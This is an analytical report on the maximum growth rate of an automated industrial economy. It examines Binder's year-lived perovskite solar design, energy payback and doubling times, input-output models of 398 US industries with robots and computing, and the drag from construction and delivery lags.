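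## How low could the energy limit go with better technology?

Most of a solar panel's weight is there to keep it working outdoors for 25 years or more. An industry that doubled every few weeks would gain little from that long life, because nearly all its panels would be new. In June 2026, Binder published a design for a solar power system in which every part is as light as it can be while still lasting a year. He estimates that the system would generate as much energy as it took to build in 4 to 28 days, depending on how far the power has to travel. Today's large solar plants take between six months and nearly four years.

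Nobody has built such a system. Some of its technology is not yet in large-scale production, and Binder allows for decades of engineering progress. He thinks fossil fuel and nuclear plants could in principle also generate as much energy as it took to build them within days or weeks. He chose solar because fossil fuels would run out and emit carbon dioxide, and because nuclear plants are large and slow to build.

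### A power station made of plastic film

The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, much like the sheets farmers spread over soil to keep down weeds. Machines would unroll it on the ground and staple it down. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly. The upper layer converts visible light and the lower one near-infrared. Each layer is half a micrometre thick, which is enough to capture about 99 percent of the light it can use.

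A square metre weighs about 100 g and takes 4.1 MJ to make. The perovskite accounts for only 5 g and 0.3 MJ of this. About half the energy goes into the plastic, and most of the rest into aluminium oxide coatings that keep out moisture.

A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. The panel turns a quarter of this into electricity and loses a fifth of that to dust, heat and other causes, which leaves 40 watts. At that rate it generates 4.1 MJ in 1.2 days.

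The rest of the system takes longer to recover the energy used to make it. Copper cables carry the current to a converter in the middle of each hectare, which raises the voltage for long-distance transmission on an aluminium line. The cables and converter add 43 g and 1.9 MJ per square metre of panel. The line and its steel towers take 0.44 MJ per kilowatt carried per kilometre.

Binder uses iron-air batteries to supply power at night. They charge by turning iron ore into metallic iron and discharge by letting the iron rust again. The ore costs almost nothing, but making the battery takes 3.8 MJ for each megajoule it can deliver in a cycle, and it returns only about 55 percent of the electricity put into it. Lithium-ion batteries return 85 to 90 percent but need roughly ten times as much material. Binder's figures imply about 12 hours of storage, which is enough for a night but not for several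 cloudy days in a row.

The table divides the payback time among the parts of the system.

| Distance to users | Panels (days) | Cables, converters and lines (days) | Batteries (days) | Total payback, today's processes (days) | Total payback, thermodynamic floor (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 km | 1.8 | 6.6 | 2.0 | 10.4 | 3.4 |
| 3,000 km | 2.3 | 23.8 | 2.2 | 28.4 | 9.9 |

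When power is sent 1,000 km, the electrical equipment takes more energy to make than the panels and batteries together, so an industry trying to grow quickly would put its factories next to its panels. A long line also needs about 2.5 times as much metal without batteries, because it has to carry the midday peak and losses grow with the square of the current. Leaving out the batteries shortens the payback time from 4.3 to 1.7 days if the factories are next to the panels, but lengthens it from 10.4 to 12.3 days if they are 1,000 km away. Smelters that have to stay hot overnight need batteries in either case.

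### Why weight matters more than efficiency

The panel's payback time depends on three quantities:

payback time = weight per square metre × energy per kilogram / electricity per square metre

Better solar cells can raise efficiency by less than a factor of two, since the theoretical maximum for a cell with two absorbing layers is about 46 percent and Binder assumes 25 percent. Reaching that maximum would shorten the 10.4 days by less than a day. The energy needed per kilogram differs by about a factor of ten among most materials.

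Weight can change far more. The solar plant in the earlier payback estimates weighed about 120 kg per kilowatt, or about 30 kg per square metre at 25 percent efficiency. Binder's panel, cables and converter weigh 0.14 kg per square metre, about 200 times less. A 3 mm sheet of glass would weigh 75 times as much as the whole film of the same area.

The formula does not include a panel's lifetime. *Circularity in Perovskite-Based Tandem Photovoltaics for Terawatt-Scale Deployment* (Sekkat, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that extending a panel's life from 10 to 25 years halves its climate impact but leaves its energy payback time unchanged. In an industry that doubles every 13 days, the average panel is only 19 days old. Making glass to protect a panel in its twentieth year uses energy now and brings no return until the industry is vastly larger.

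Short-lived equipment would not be especially wasteful once growth stopped, either. Replacing the whole 1,000 km system every year would take 10.4 days of its output, or about 3 percent of the year's total, while the Kansas solar plant described earlier needs about 7 percent of its lifetime output to replace itself. Disposable panels make little sense today mainly because somebody would have to lay new ones every year, but Binder assumes there would be plenty of robots to do it.

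### How close industry is to the thermodynamic floor

The last column of the table assumes that industry makes every material with the least energy physics allows. For iron, this is the energy needed to split the ore into iron and oxygen. Splitting 160 g of hematite, a common iron ore, yields 112 g of iron and takes at least 742 kilojoules, or 6.6 MJ per kilogram of iron. Making steel today takes 13 MJ per kilogram, according to Binder. For aluminium, the minimum is 29 MJ per kilogram, compared with 76 MJ today.

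Binder compared 123 materials and found that most have energy floors between a few megajoules and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram. Eleven have floors below zero. Copper is one example, because the sulphur in its ore releases more energy as it oxidises than the minimum needed to extract the metal. In practice, copper still takes 37 MJ per kilogram, partly because miners must crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

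The best iron and aluminium plants use about twice the theoretical minimum energy, and decades of engineering have hardly changed that ratio. For the whole power system, the floor is about three to four times lower than today's processes would allow. Industry is unlikely to reach that floor, because saving more energy usually takes extra equipment, such as heat exchangers, which is a heavy burden for a fast-growing industry.

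### Adding the factories

These payback times leave out the energy needed to build the smelters, chip plants and vehicles that make and install the system. In a slow-growing economy this hardly matters, because the energy used to build a factory is spread over decades of products. It matters more in a fast-growing economy, where most factories are too new to have made much.

Suppose a machine takes M megajoules to build and makes n units a day, and each unit directly takes E megajoules. For production to grow at a rate g per day, the industry has to add g new machines a day for every machine it already has. That adds gM/n megajoules to the energy cost of each unit:

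energy per unit = E + gM/n = E(1 + gb), where b = M/(nE)

The quantity b is the machine's breakeven time, the time it must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it. An aluminium smelting pot in Binder's design takes 2,630 GJ to build and uses about 62,000 GJ a year to make about 810 tonnes of aluminium, so its breakeven time is 16 days. Building new pots adds about 0.1 percent to the energy needed to make aluminium if industry grows by 3 percent a year, and 80 percent if it grows by 5 percent a day.

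Binder estimated breakeven times for 36 processes. Together they turn the payback time from a fixed number into one that rises with growth:

T = A + gB

A is the payback time without factories, 10.4 days for the 1,000 km system with storage. B is the sum, over all the processes, of each one's share of A multiplied by its breakeven time, and comes to 154 days². Because the maximum growth rate is 1/T,

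1 = gA + g²B

and the solution is

g = [−A + √(A² + 4B)] / 2B = (−10.4 + 26.9) / 308 = 0.054 per day

The power system could then double in 13 days, compared with seven if factories required no energy. Binder calculates that the time needed to process materials, install the equipment and build the factories raises the doubling time to about 16 days, excluding transport between sites.

Aluminium smelting contributes almost a third of B. The plant that makes silicon switches for the converters accounts for only about 1 percent of the direct energy but 11 percent of B, because it has to run for five months to break even. The factories also limit the gains from better chemistry. If the system's materials took only the thermodynamic minimum energy to make, but the factories took as much energy to build as before, the doubling time would fall only to about ten days. If the factories' own materials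 also took the minimum, it would fall to about six days.

This calculation assumes that all the power goes into expansion. If half of it goes to other uses, the left side of the equation becomes 0.5 and the doubling time rises to 21 days. If four-fifths goes to other uses, the doubling time rises to 44 days.

Binder also repeated the calculation with the amount of equipment that American industry uses today, and the doubling time rose from 13 to 32 days. Lighter factories explain only part of the difference. He lists present-day breakeven times for the ten processes that contribute most to B, and substituting those raises the doubling time to only about 18 days. The largest difference is in freight, where trucks now take two years to break even and Binder's fleet, which runs around the clock, takes 38 days. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from suppliers that appear in national statistics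 but not in his 36 processes. He argues that a minimal supply chain could do without them, which is hard to verify until someone tries to build one. Even so, a doubling time of a month would be much shorter than that of current solar power.

### Can perovskite panels last a year?

Perovskite decays in heat and moisture, and its short life has long kept it out of the solar market. The better modules can now last a year outdoors, though with noticeable losses. *Outdoor Measurements of Perovskite Modules* (2026) describes two modules that spent a year at a test site in northern Italy, where one lost about 3 percentage points of efficiency and the other lost more. Both started at 14.1 percent, according to TaiyangNews' *Outdoor Performance Of Perovskite Modules*, so the better one lost about a fifth of its output.

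Heat may make this worse. The most durable of a set of tiny modules in Cyprus kept 78 percent of their efficiency after a year, according to I-Connect007's *Imec, Partners Show Outdoor Stability of Highly Anticipated Perovskite Solar Modules*. In cooler Berlin, *Learnings from Long-Term Outdoor Monitoring of (Lab- and Industry-scale) Perovskite-Based Solar Cells* reports that six full-size modules combining perovskite with silicon ran for a year without abnormal changes. None of these modules was the kind of thin plastic film that Binder proposes.

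A fast-growing industry could tolerate such losses. If panels lose 22 percent of their output over a year at a steady rate, a fleet with an average age of 19 days loses only about 1 percent. Early damage would matter much more, and it occurs in modules on plastic. Wąsiak-Maciejak, Ścigaj and colleagues (2026) sealed five perovskite modules between plastic foils and kept them at 85°C and 85 percent humidity, a standard accelerated test. The best retained 80 percent of its efficiency after 1,026 hours. Its output fell sharply in the first 66 hours and then partly recovered, which the researchers attribute to stress from layers that expand by different amounts when heated. Panels lying on desert ground would undergo a milder version of this stress every day.

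Efficiency is closer to what Binder needs. A Chinese group reached 22.0 percent with a 0.72-square-metre module, and its modules retained 96 percent of their efficiency after 2,200 hours of operation, according to pv magazine's *Chinese scientists achieve record-breaking 24.0% efficieny for large-area perovskite solar modules* (2026). Binder's design would need a quarter more film at 20 percent efficiency than at 25, but its doubling time would rise by less than a day.

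Mass production of perovskite modules has only just begun. The founder of the Chinese manufacturer GCL Optoelectronic told TaiyangNews in the interview *GCL Details Perovskite Commercialization & 4T Tandems* that the company planned to deliver 50 to 70 megawatts in 2026, its first year of mass production. He expected consistency to be the hardest problem of the next few years, because a good module can last a long time but a bad one may fail very soon. GCL makes its standard modules on glass, but it also has a flexible one with an efficiency of almost 22 percent.

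### What if the panels take more energy?

Published energy figures for perovskite panels are far higher than Binder's. In the studies that Sekkat and colleagues reviewed, panels with two perovskite layers have a median energy payback time of 0.33 years, compared with 1.3 years for perovskite on silicon. The silicon version takes 13,840 MJ per kilowatt of peak capacity to make, so judging by the ratio of payback times, the all-perovskite version should take roughly 3,500 MJ. Binder's film takes 16 MJ, about 1/200 as much.

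Some of this gap comes from heavier packaging. Much of the rest probably comes from processing, since Sekkat and colleagues list vacuum deposition, transparent electrodes and encapsulation among the main sources of these panels' carbon footprint. They caution that the studies are preliminary and often describe laboratory devices, so a mature factory should need much less energy. They also calculate that replacing the silicon with perovskite cuts the energy needed for the cell's raw materials by more than 99 percent, which supports Binder's view that the perovskite itself takes very little energy.

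However, Binder's estimate of the energy needed for the thin layers is the weakest point in the design. He multiplies the thermodynamic minimum by a factor typical of mature processes, which makes the energy proportional to the layer's weight. But vacuum pumps and ovens use energy according to the area they treat, even if the layer weighs only a few grams.

More robust packaging would increase the energy needed to make a panel. In the plastic modules of Wąsiak-Maciejak and colleagues, the barrier foils and adhesive total about 0.8 mm of plastic, compared with less than 0.08 mm in Binder's film. A panel with that much plastic would weigh about eight times as much as Binder's and take about six times as much energy to make. Their best sealed module was also only 14.8 percent efficient, so the panel energy per watt would be about ten times what Binder assumes.

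The next table applies the equation for g to the 1,000 km system. It assumes that B rises in proportion to A, meaning that the extra material needs as much factory equipment per unit of energy as the rest of the system does.

| Change to the design | A (days) | B (days²) | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 154 | 13 |
| Panels take 3 times the energy | 14 | 207 | 16 |
| Panels take 10 times the energy, as with thick plastic and 14.8% efficiency | 26 | 391 | 26 |
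| Panels take 215 times the energy, as in published studies | 392 | 5,800 | about 280 |
| The whole system takes 10 times the energy | 104 | 1,540 | 81 |

Panels several times heavier would therefore add only days or a couple of weeks to the doubling time, because the film accounts for less than a fifth of the system's energy. If processing took as much energy as current studies report, the doubling time would rise to about nine months. It might be nearer four months, since those studies count electricity as primary energy and an industry with its own solar power would need less. Both figures are still months instead of weeks, so Binder's result depends on manufacturers eliminating most of this processing energy.

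### Batteries, wind and land

Existing iron-air batteries are designed to discharge more slowly than Binder needs. Form Energy, the American company that developed them, has shown in the field that its battery can discharge for more than 100 hours, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Google bets big on 30GWh of Form Energy's iron-air battery storage*. Binder needs batteries that empty overnight, about eight times as fast. The same article cites an estimate that iron-air batteries return 40 to 50 percent of the electricity put into them, a little less than Binder assumes. At 40 percent, the system would need about a fifth more panels, which hardly changes the result.

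Binder thinks the biggest open question about storage is how long the battery's catalyst will last. The catalyst helps the iron react with oxygen from the air. It has to last a year, but researchers have run it only for hundreds of hours. If it fails, simpler catalysts would lower the efficiency to about 50 percent. A larger risk is that fast-discharging batteries turn out much heavier than his design. If they took five times as much energy to make, the doubling time would be about 20 days.

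The reader of *The Industrial Explosion* who expected panels to become too fragile for a windstorm raised a reasonable concern about this film. A wind of 20 metres per second exerts a pressure of about 240 newtons per square metre, while the film weighs about 1 newton per square metre. Only part of that pressure acts on a sheet lying flat, but if wind gets under an edge, the sheet's weight cannot hold it down, so the staples must. Binder allows 11 g of steel per square metre for them. Using ten times as much would raise the energy needed to make the panel by about a third and add less than a day to the doubling time. Even if a storm destroyed a whole field, making new film would take less energy than the field normally produces in two days.

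Dust would collect on panels that lie flat on the ground. If it halved their output, the industry would need twice as much film, and the doubling time would rise to about 15 days. Robots could sweep the panels, though sand might scratch a protective coating only a micrometre thick.

Land would end growth at this pace fairly soon, though it would not slow the early doublings. At 40 watts per square metre, supplying the 18 terawatts the world now uses would take 450,000 km². Losses in the batteries and a 1,000 km power line would increase this to nearly 700,000 km², about the area of Texas. An industry of that size that doubled every 13 days would have to cover another 37,000 km² every day, roughly the area of Taiwan. It would run out of land after eight more doublings, in less than four months. Scarce elements such as caesium and iodine could become a problem sooner.

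### How far to trust the estimates

Binder used Anthropic's AI models Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 to help design the components, to size the factories and to estimate how long each would take to build. He warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, but thinks a payback time of around ten days is fairly robust because the energy is spread over many materials and parts.

That argument works for independent errors, which partly cancel out. It doesn't help if most of the estimates are wrong in the same direction, which could easily happen when a designer looks for the lightest version of every part that might work. The case in the table where the whole system takes ten times as much energy is a rough test of this. Its doubling time is under three months, still faster than today's solar plants could manage even at the best sites.

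The design covers only the power supply and the factories that make it. Recovering the energy used to make other machinery, at today's weights, takes five months to 1.8 years. The design's power system adds only about 11 days to that, so an industry that supplies its own energy could double in four to fifteen months at best, compared with eight months to 2.7 years with current solar plants. To double in weeks, the industry would also have to make its other machines with far less energy.

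## What limits growth when every industry is counted together?

A solar plant needs steel, a steelworks needs cranes, and a crane factory needs power. Energy payback times count only the energy these industries use. Analysts can include the other inputs by using government statistics on what industries buy from each other and how much equipment they own.

Davidson and Hadshar make a first estimate by dividing manufacturers' physical capital by the value they add in a year. According to Forethought, US manufacturers added $2.6 billion of value in 2022 using $5.4 billion of physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. Both figures must be in trillions, though the error does not affect the ratio. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025) puts manufacturing value added that year at $2,684.5 billion. The Bureau of Economic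 Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025) values all private non-residential capital at $33.7 trillion, so $5.4 trillion is plausible for manufacturing.

Strictly, two years is a payback time, so manufacturers could double in 0.69 of that, or 1.4 years, if new factories started work at once. Davidson and Hadshar use a different method to reach a doubling time of about a year. They leave out the cost of the robots that would replace workers, but expect running factories day and night to more than offset this cost. They also think AI management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four.

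Their other estimate, which they trust less, starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year. It would earn back its price in five months. But that price covers only a small part of the robot factory's cost, because the factory's owner spreads the cost over perhaps ten years. An industry that doubles every year has to recover that cost about ten times as fast. Allowing for this and for the expense of building quickly, they again estimate a doubling time of roughly a year.

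An average for all manufacturing is flawed because most manufacturers do not make machines. US manufacturers added $2.4 trillion of value in 2025, measured in 2017 prices, according to Thomas's *Annual Report on the U.S. Manufacturing Economy*. Machinery accounted for $141 billion of that, primary metals for $99 billion, and food, drink and tobacco for $292 billion. The average also leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that supply the factories and would have to grow with them.

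### Two industries, by hand

Input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, lists what each industry needs from the others. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest growth such a list allows. The method is easiest to follow in an imaginary economy with no workers and only two industries.

| To produce each year | Energy used | Machines needed |
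|---|---|---|
| One machine | 10 units | 1.5 |
| One unit of energy | none | 0.05 |

The machine industry needs 150 machines and 1,000 units of energy to make 100 machines a year. The energy industry needs 50 machines to supply that energy. Together, these 200 machines make 100 more each year. If three-quarters of the new machines go to the machine industry and the rest to energy, the whole economy grows by 50 percent a year and doubles in 1.4 years. If a tenth of the machines wore out every year, 20 of the 100 new ones would be replacements and growth would fall to 40 percent.

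Without wear, the growth rate is

g = 1 / (m + a × e)

where m is the 1.5 machines needed to make one machine a year, a is the 10 units of energy that go into a machine, and e is the 0.05 machines needed to supply one unit of energy a year. The bottom of the fraction is the economy's reproduction time, which is two years. Making machines accounts for 1.5 years of it and energy for half a year.

That half-year is also the energy payback time of the power plants, since each machine in the energy industry takes 10 units of energy to make and delivers 20 a year. The economy could grow 200 percent a year if energy were the only limit, and 67 percent if the machine industry were the only limit. It grows more slowly than either rate because both industries need machines from the same output.

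The example also shows how energy can be a small part of cost but a much larger part of reproduction time. If the machine industry still employs people, and machine owners charge 10 percent of a machine's price for a year's use, energy accounts for 5 percent of a new machine's price, the industry's own equipment for 15 percent, and wages for 80 percent. Without wages, energy makes up a quarter of the remaining cost, although it is no scarcer than before.

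With more industries, the sums become too long to do by hand, but the principle is the same:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists every industry's yearly output. Ax is the output that industries use up in production, such as the steel in cars. Dx is the output that replaces worn-out capital, and gBx is the new capital needed to grow at rate g. The maximum growth rate is the value of g at which this balance holds for every industry when nobody consumes anything.

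### Four hundred industries

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses 2017 statistics to fill in these lists for 398 American industries. He then adds a robot industry and a computing industry to do the work of employees. A robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers, because it hardly ever stops. A server, including its share of the data centre, costs $425,000 and replaces about 130 workers.

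| How intensively plants run | Growth per year, free labour | Growth per year, robots and computing | Doubling time (years) | Doubling time if robots and computing cost 10 times as much (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Full capacity within present shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 1.7 |
| Day and night, with normal stoppages | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

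Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows. Costlier mining and energy, together with delays in construction and delivery, would lengthen those doubling times to 1.2 years in one case and nine months in the other. Binder estimates that the economy would double every 20 months if people consumed half the output.

Robots and data centres make up only about 2 percent of output in this economy, but in Binder's table a tenfold increase in their cost still lengthens the doubling time from 0.88 to 1.5 years. He understates this effect when he writes, based on their small share, that such an increase would not slow growth significantly. He also uses a central estimate of the computing needed to replace a worker, when the plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If replacing a worker took 100 times as much computing as he assumes, a server would replace only one or two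 people, and computing could become a serious limit.

In the fastest-growing economy, construction rises from today's 5 percent of output to 20 percent, machinery from 1 to 17 percent and primary metals from 0.6 to 7 percent. This shift would take several years, and the growth rates apply only once it is complete.

Results are similar for other rich countries. With free labour and plants running as they do now, the maximum growth rate ranges from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, which means a doubling time of about 1.8 years in Germany and one year in France. Binder excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the rates were higher but the data are unreliable.

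A very different model gives growth rates of the same order. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, treat the economy as a single industry that can buy AI workers for about $15,000 each. The economy grows by at least 30 percent a year if people save a fifth of output. Since growth in the model is proportional to saving, it would grow by about 150 percent a year if they saved everything. The two models are not fully independent, because both use the same earlier estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain. This model also doesn't help settle whether energy limits growth, because it doesn't treat energy as a separate industry, though Erdil and Besiroglu list energy among the inputs that might hold growth back.

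### Choosing methods for cheap labour

One objection to Binder's calculation is that it assumes every industry keeps its 2017 methods. Robots would have little need for office blocks and car parks. Industries would also have less reason to use labour-saving machinery, since Binder estimates that robots and computing would cost about 8 percent of the wages they replace.

Binder later allowed for such changes. He is most confident about removing whatever exists only for employees, such as offices and payroll services. Industry could also use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, as in his design for solar panels that last only a year. Better management would also help. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant that outperforms 90 percent of its competitors gets about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant does, and he assumes AI could close about a third of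 that gap.

Binder also looked for methods that manufacturers have abandoned. Since 1947 the maximum growth rate of the American economy has more than halved, mainly because companies replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but required more capital per unit of output. If labour became cheap again, some of the old methods would be preferable. Binder found 97 industries whose products he could compare across the decades, and had a computer choose the best method for each from the statistics for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017.

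The results below include delays in construction and delivery.

| Production methods | Growth per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods, without offices and services for employees | 0.88 | 9.4 |
| The same, with better management, shorter-lived equipment and more labour in place of machinery | 1.28–1.41 | 6 |
| Best methods since 1947 for the most comparable goods, without offices and services for employees | 1.12 | 7.4 |
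| Best methods since 1947 for all 97 industries, with better management and shorter-lived equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 |

Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The slower half of that range has better support. The 7.4-month figure compares goods such as electricity by physical quantity, whereas the fastest cases also compare machinery by inflation-adjusted sales, which may not capture changes in quality. The upper figures in both ranges also rely on the AI model Claude's estimates, not measurements, of how far engineers could reduce the capital in buildings and machines.

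### Why no single industry sets the pace

Binder's payback times for individual industries count only each industry's own product. A steelworks, for example, has to supply only the steel in its own buildings and equipment and in the equipment its suppliers wear out while serving it. The next table assumes 2017 methods without offices and services for employees. It also leaves out delays, so growth is 1.15 a year instead of 0.88.

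| Industry | Payback, present energy supply (years) | Payback, all-electric economy with today's solar panels (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.111 | 0.011 |
| Electric power generation | 0.082 | 1.566 |
| Machine tools | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Machine shops | 0.052 | 0.053 |
| Iron and steel | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| Cranes, conveyors and other handling equipment | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Computing | 0.028 | 0.028 |
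| **Whole economy: reproduction time** | **0.87** | **2.1** |
| **Whole economy: maximum growth per year** | **1.15** | **0.48** |

With the present energy supply, every industry listed could replace its own capital in under 0.12 years, or about six weeks, but the whole economy needs 0.87 years. The steel industry can produce as much steel as was invested in it within 18 days, but building another steelworks also requires more machine tools, buildings, trucks and power, which all take time to produce.

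In the two-industry example, the payback times of the industries added up to the reproduction time of the economy. That rule is exact only if all industries use the same mix of equipment, but it is a useful guide here. The payback times of the seven industries in the table add up to 0.45 years, about half the economy's reproduction time, and the hundreds of other industries probably account for most of the rest. Because growth is limited by all the industries together, the rule implies that halving the payback time of machine tools would shorten the reproduction time by only about 0.04 years and make the economy grow about 5 percent faster.

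If the power is solar, power generation alone accounts for 1.57 years, about three-quarters of the reproduction time. The maximum growth rate falls to 0.48 a year, so the economy doubles in 1.4 years instead of about seven months. This doubling time is within the range of eight months to 2.7 years implied by the energy payback times of machines and solar plants, even though those payback times came from physical quantities rather than economic statistics.

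Binder's model suggests that an economy would grow only slightly faster on nuclear power than on solar. With offices and services for employees still included, the economy grows at 0.50 a year on nuclear power at projected 2030 costs, compared with 0.45 on solar with four hours of batteries and 0.79 on the present energy supply. The steel and concrete in a reactor take little energy to make relative to the electricity it generates, but a reactor also ties up a great deal of machinery and construction work.

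### What free energy would change

Binder removed all energy inputs from the model to find out how much energy slows growth. With the present energy supply, this raised the maximum growth rate from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year.

The reproduction time therefore fell from 0.87 to 0.67 years, so energy had accounted for about 23 percent of it. The payback table gives nearly the same answer, with oil and gas extraction and power generation together taking 0.19 years, or 22 percent. Energy is only a small share of manufacturing costs, and much of the difference is probably due to wages, as in the two-industry example, where energy's share rose once there were no wages to pay.

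Even if energy were free, the economy would still take 77 percent as long to reproduce itself. A more realistic improvement, such as halving the equipment that energy ties up, would make the economy grow about 13 percent faster. Energy is the largest single item in the reproduction loop, but it is not the binding limit, because the economy would also gain from improvements almost anywhere else.

Binder does not report the same test for the solar economy, but the result is easy to estimate. If energy were free, it would hardly matter how the economy had generated it, so growth should again be about 1.5 a year. That is three times the 0.48 that today's solar panels allow, which means energy accounts for about two-thirds of the reproduction time. If everything except power generation were free instead, growth could rise to at most 0.64 a year, the limit set by solar's payback time, so energy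 is clearly the binding limit in this economy.

Energy would limit growth much less if manufacturers could build solar equipment like Binder's lightweight design. With storage and a 1,000 km power line, that system would take about 11 days at these growth rates to generate the energy used to build it and its factories. Everything else needs 0.67 years, so energy would account for only about 4 percent of the total reproduction time. Industry would then grow at a rate of about 1.4 a year and double in about six months.

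### Can dollars stand in for tonnes?

All these results are based on dollar values, but growth depends on physical quantities, and prices in an automated economy would be very different from those of 2017. Binder replies that the statistics are detailed enough to track tonnes and kilowatt-hours closely. He notes that in 1945 Leontief used similar input-output tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was within a couple of percentage points. That is encouraging, but Leontief was projecting five years ahead in an economy whose mix of industries stayed roughly the same, whereas machinery's share of output would rise sixteenfold in Binder's automated economy.

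A change in prices alone does not affect the growth rate. In the two-industry example, if energy costs $1 a unit, building a machine takes $10 of energy, and supplying a dollar's worth of energy a year takes 0.05 machines. If the price doubles, building a machine takes $20 of energy, but supplying a dollar's worth a year takes only 0.025 machines. Multiplying the two figures gives half a year in both cases.

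This works only if all buyers pay the same price. Aluminium smelters usually pay much less for a kilowatt-hour than machine shops do, so they get more electricity per dollar. An economy that made far more metal would therefore need more power than we would estimate from the dollar figures, and the free-energy test probably understates the importance of energy somewhat.

### Bottlenecks inside an industry

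The statistics are also less detailed for capital. They show what each of the 398 industries buys, but they give capital only for about 70 broader groups. Binder assigns every industry its group's average, so in his model a maker of machine tools needs as much capital per dollar of sales as a maker of farm machinery.

An industry's average capital requirement can hide a product that is much harder to expand. Suppose 95 percent of the industry's output needs $1 of capital per dollar of yearly sales and the other 5 percent, a specialised machine, needs $10. The average is $1.45. If a fast-growing economy needs the machine to make up twice as large a share of output, the average rises to $1.90, or 31 percent more.

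Broad categories can also make growth look slower. When Binder analysed the United States with only 45 industries, the maximum growth rate was 11 percent lower than with 398, at 0.54 instead of 0.61. He attributes this to averaging industries that need a lot of capital with industries that need little. The test provides little evidence about any particular product, and he accepts that a larger category could hide a shortage of advanced chips. He doubts that such a shortage would slow an economy already organised for growth, because chips are a small part of the capital it needs.

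The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) raise a more general version of this worry in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, arguing that "weak links" would restrain explosive growth. These are tasks that improve slowly and that the rest of production cannot do without. Binder's main calculation already makes the extreme assumption that no industry can substitute one physical input for another. Growth is still fast in that calculation because the economy can make more of every input on the list, including robots.

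Weak links are a stronger objection when the list of inputs omits an essential one. The statistics cover what companies bought and owned in 2017, but not the experience of the people who got new production lines to work. Binder's model assumes that any new factory has that skill from the day it opens.

A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, objected that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. The objection is fair, because the analyses estimate a maximum growth rate. An economy could grow much more slowly if people want to consume more, governments restrict construction, or one product that the statistics do not list separately turns out to be hard to make.

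## How much do construction and delivery times slow a doubling?

A factory that takes two years to build ties up steel, concrete and machines before it makes anything. Today that delay costs investors little more than interest, which at 5 percent a year adds about 10 percent to the cost of capital, as Binder calculates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. But in an economy growing at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, the same materials could have multiplied fivefold in those two years if they had been put to use immediately.

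If an industry doubles every year and each plant takes two years to build, it also needs three plants under construction for every one in operation, because in two years it will need four times as many plants. Even if planners start each plant early enough to finish on time, the plants already running have to supply the materials for all those under construction.

### Growth with a delay

Suppose an industry would grow at a rate a if new equipment started work immediately. If the equipment starts only after a lag L, the capital K that comes into use at any moment was produced a time L earlier:

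dK/dt = a × K(t − L)

An industry growing steadily at a rate g was smaller at that earlier time by a factor of e^(−gL), so

g = a × e^(−gL)

Economists call this delay "time to build". *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025) describes a growth model of the same kind, based on Bambi's 2008 work, in which output depends on the capital invested a fixed time earlier. The table gives the doubling times that follow from the formula.

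| Lag | Doubling time if a = 1 per year (days) | If a = 2 (days) | If a = 35 (days) | If a = 70 (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 253 | 127 | 7 | 4 |
| 1 month | 273 | 146 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 months | 310 | 180 | 38 | 30 |
| 6 months | 360 | 223 | 60 | 49 |
| 1 year | 446 | 297 | 97 | 81 |

Binder finds a rate of roughly 1 a year for existing production methods. At that rate, a one-month lag adds only 20 days to the doubling time. The same lag nearly triples the doubling time of an industry that could otherwise double in a week.

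The rate of 35 a year is the energy limit for Binder's lightweight solar system, which generates as much energy as it took to build in 10.4 days when it sends power 1,000 km. Suppose everything in that system took half a year to go from raw material to working equipment. With this lag, the system would double in 60 days instead of seven. Halving the energy needed to build it would be very difficult and would shorten the doubling time only to 49 days. Cutting the lag to one month instead would shorten it to 20 days. Even if the system generated the energy used to build it in a single day, the doubling time would still be 33 days with a half-year lag.

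More generally, raising a by 1 percent raises growth by 1/(1 + gL) percent, while shortening the lag by 1 percent raises it by gL/(1 + gL) percent. Shortening the lag therefore helps more than raising a by the same percentage once gL is greater than 1, which happens when the lag is longer than about 1.4 doubling times. *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) finds the same two cases for a new technology that expands as fast as its own industry allows. The rate of reinvestment determines how fast the technology grows if building is quick, but if building is slow, its growth takes about as long as its construction.

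### Delays with today's production methods

Binder divides capital into structures and equipment, which have about equal weight in his fastest-growing economy. That economy grows at 0.79 a year if there are no delays and plants run day and night with normal stoppages. A six-month lag on everything lowers the rate to 0.58, almost exactly what the formula gives for a single industry.

His combined estimate assumes an average lag of one month for equipment and six months for structures. He first doubles the capital needed for mining and fossil fuels, which lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.70 a year. The lags then lower it to 0.59, so the economy doubles in 1.2 years instead of one. If plants ran every hour of the week, the lags would lower growth from 1.20 to 0.95, a proportionally larger drop because the same delay forgoes more growth when growth is faster.

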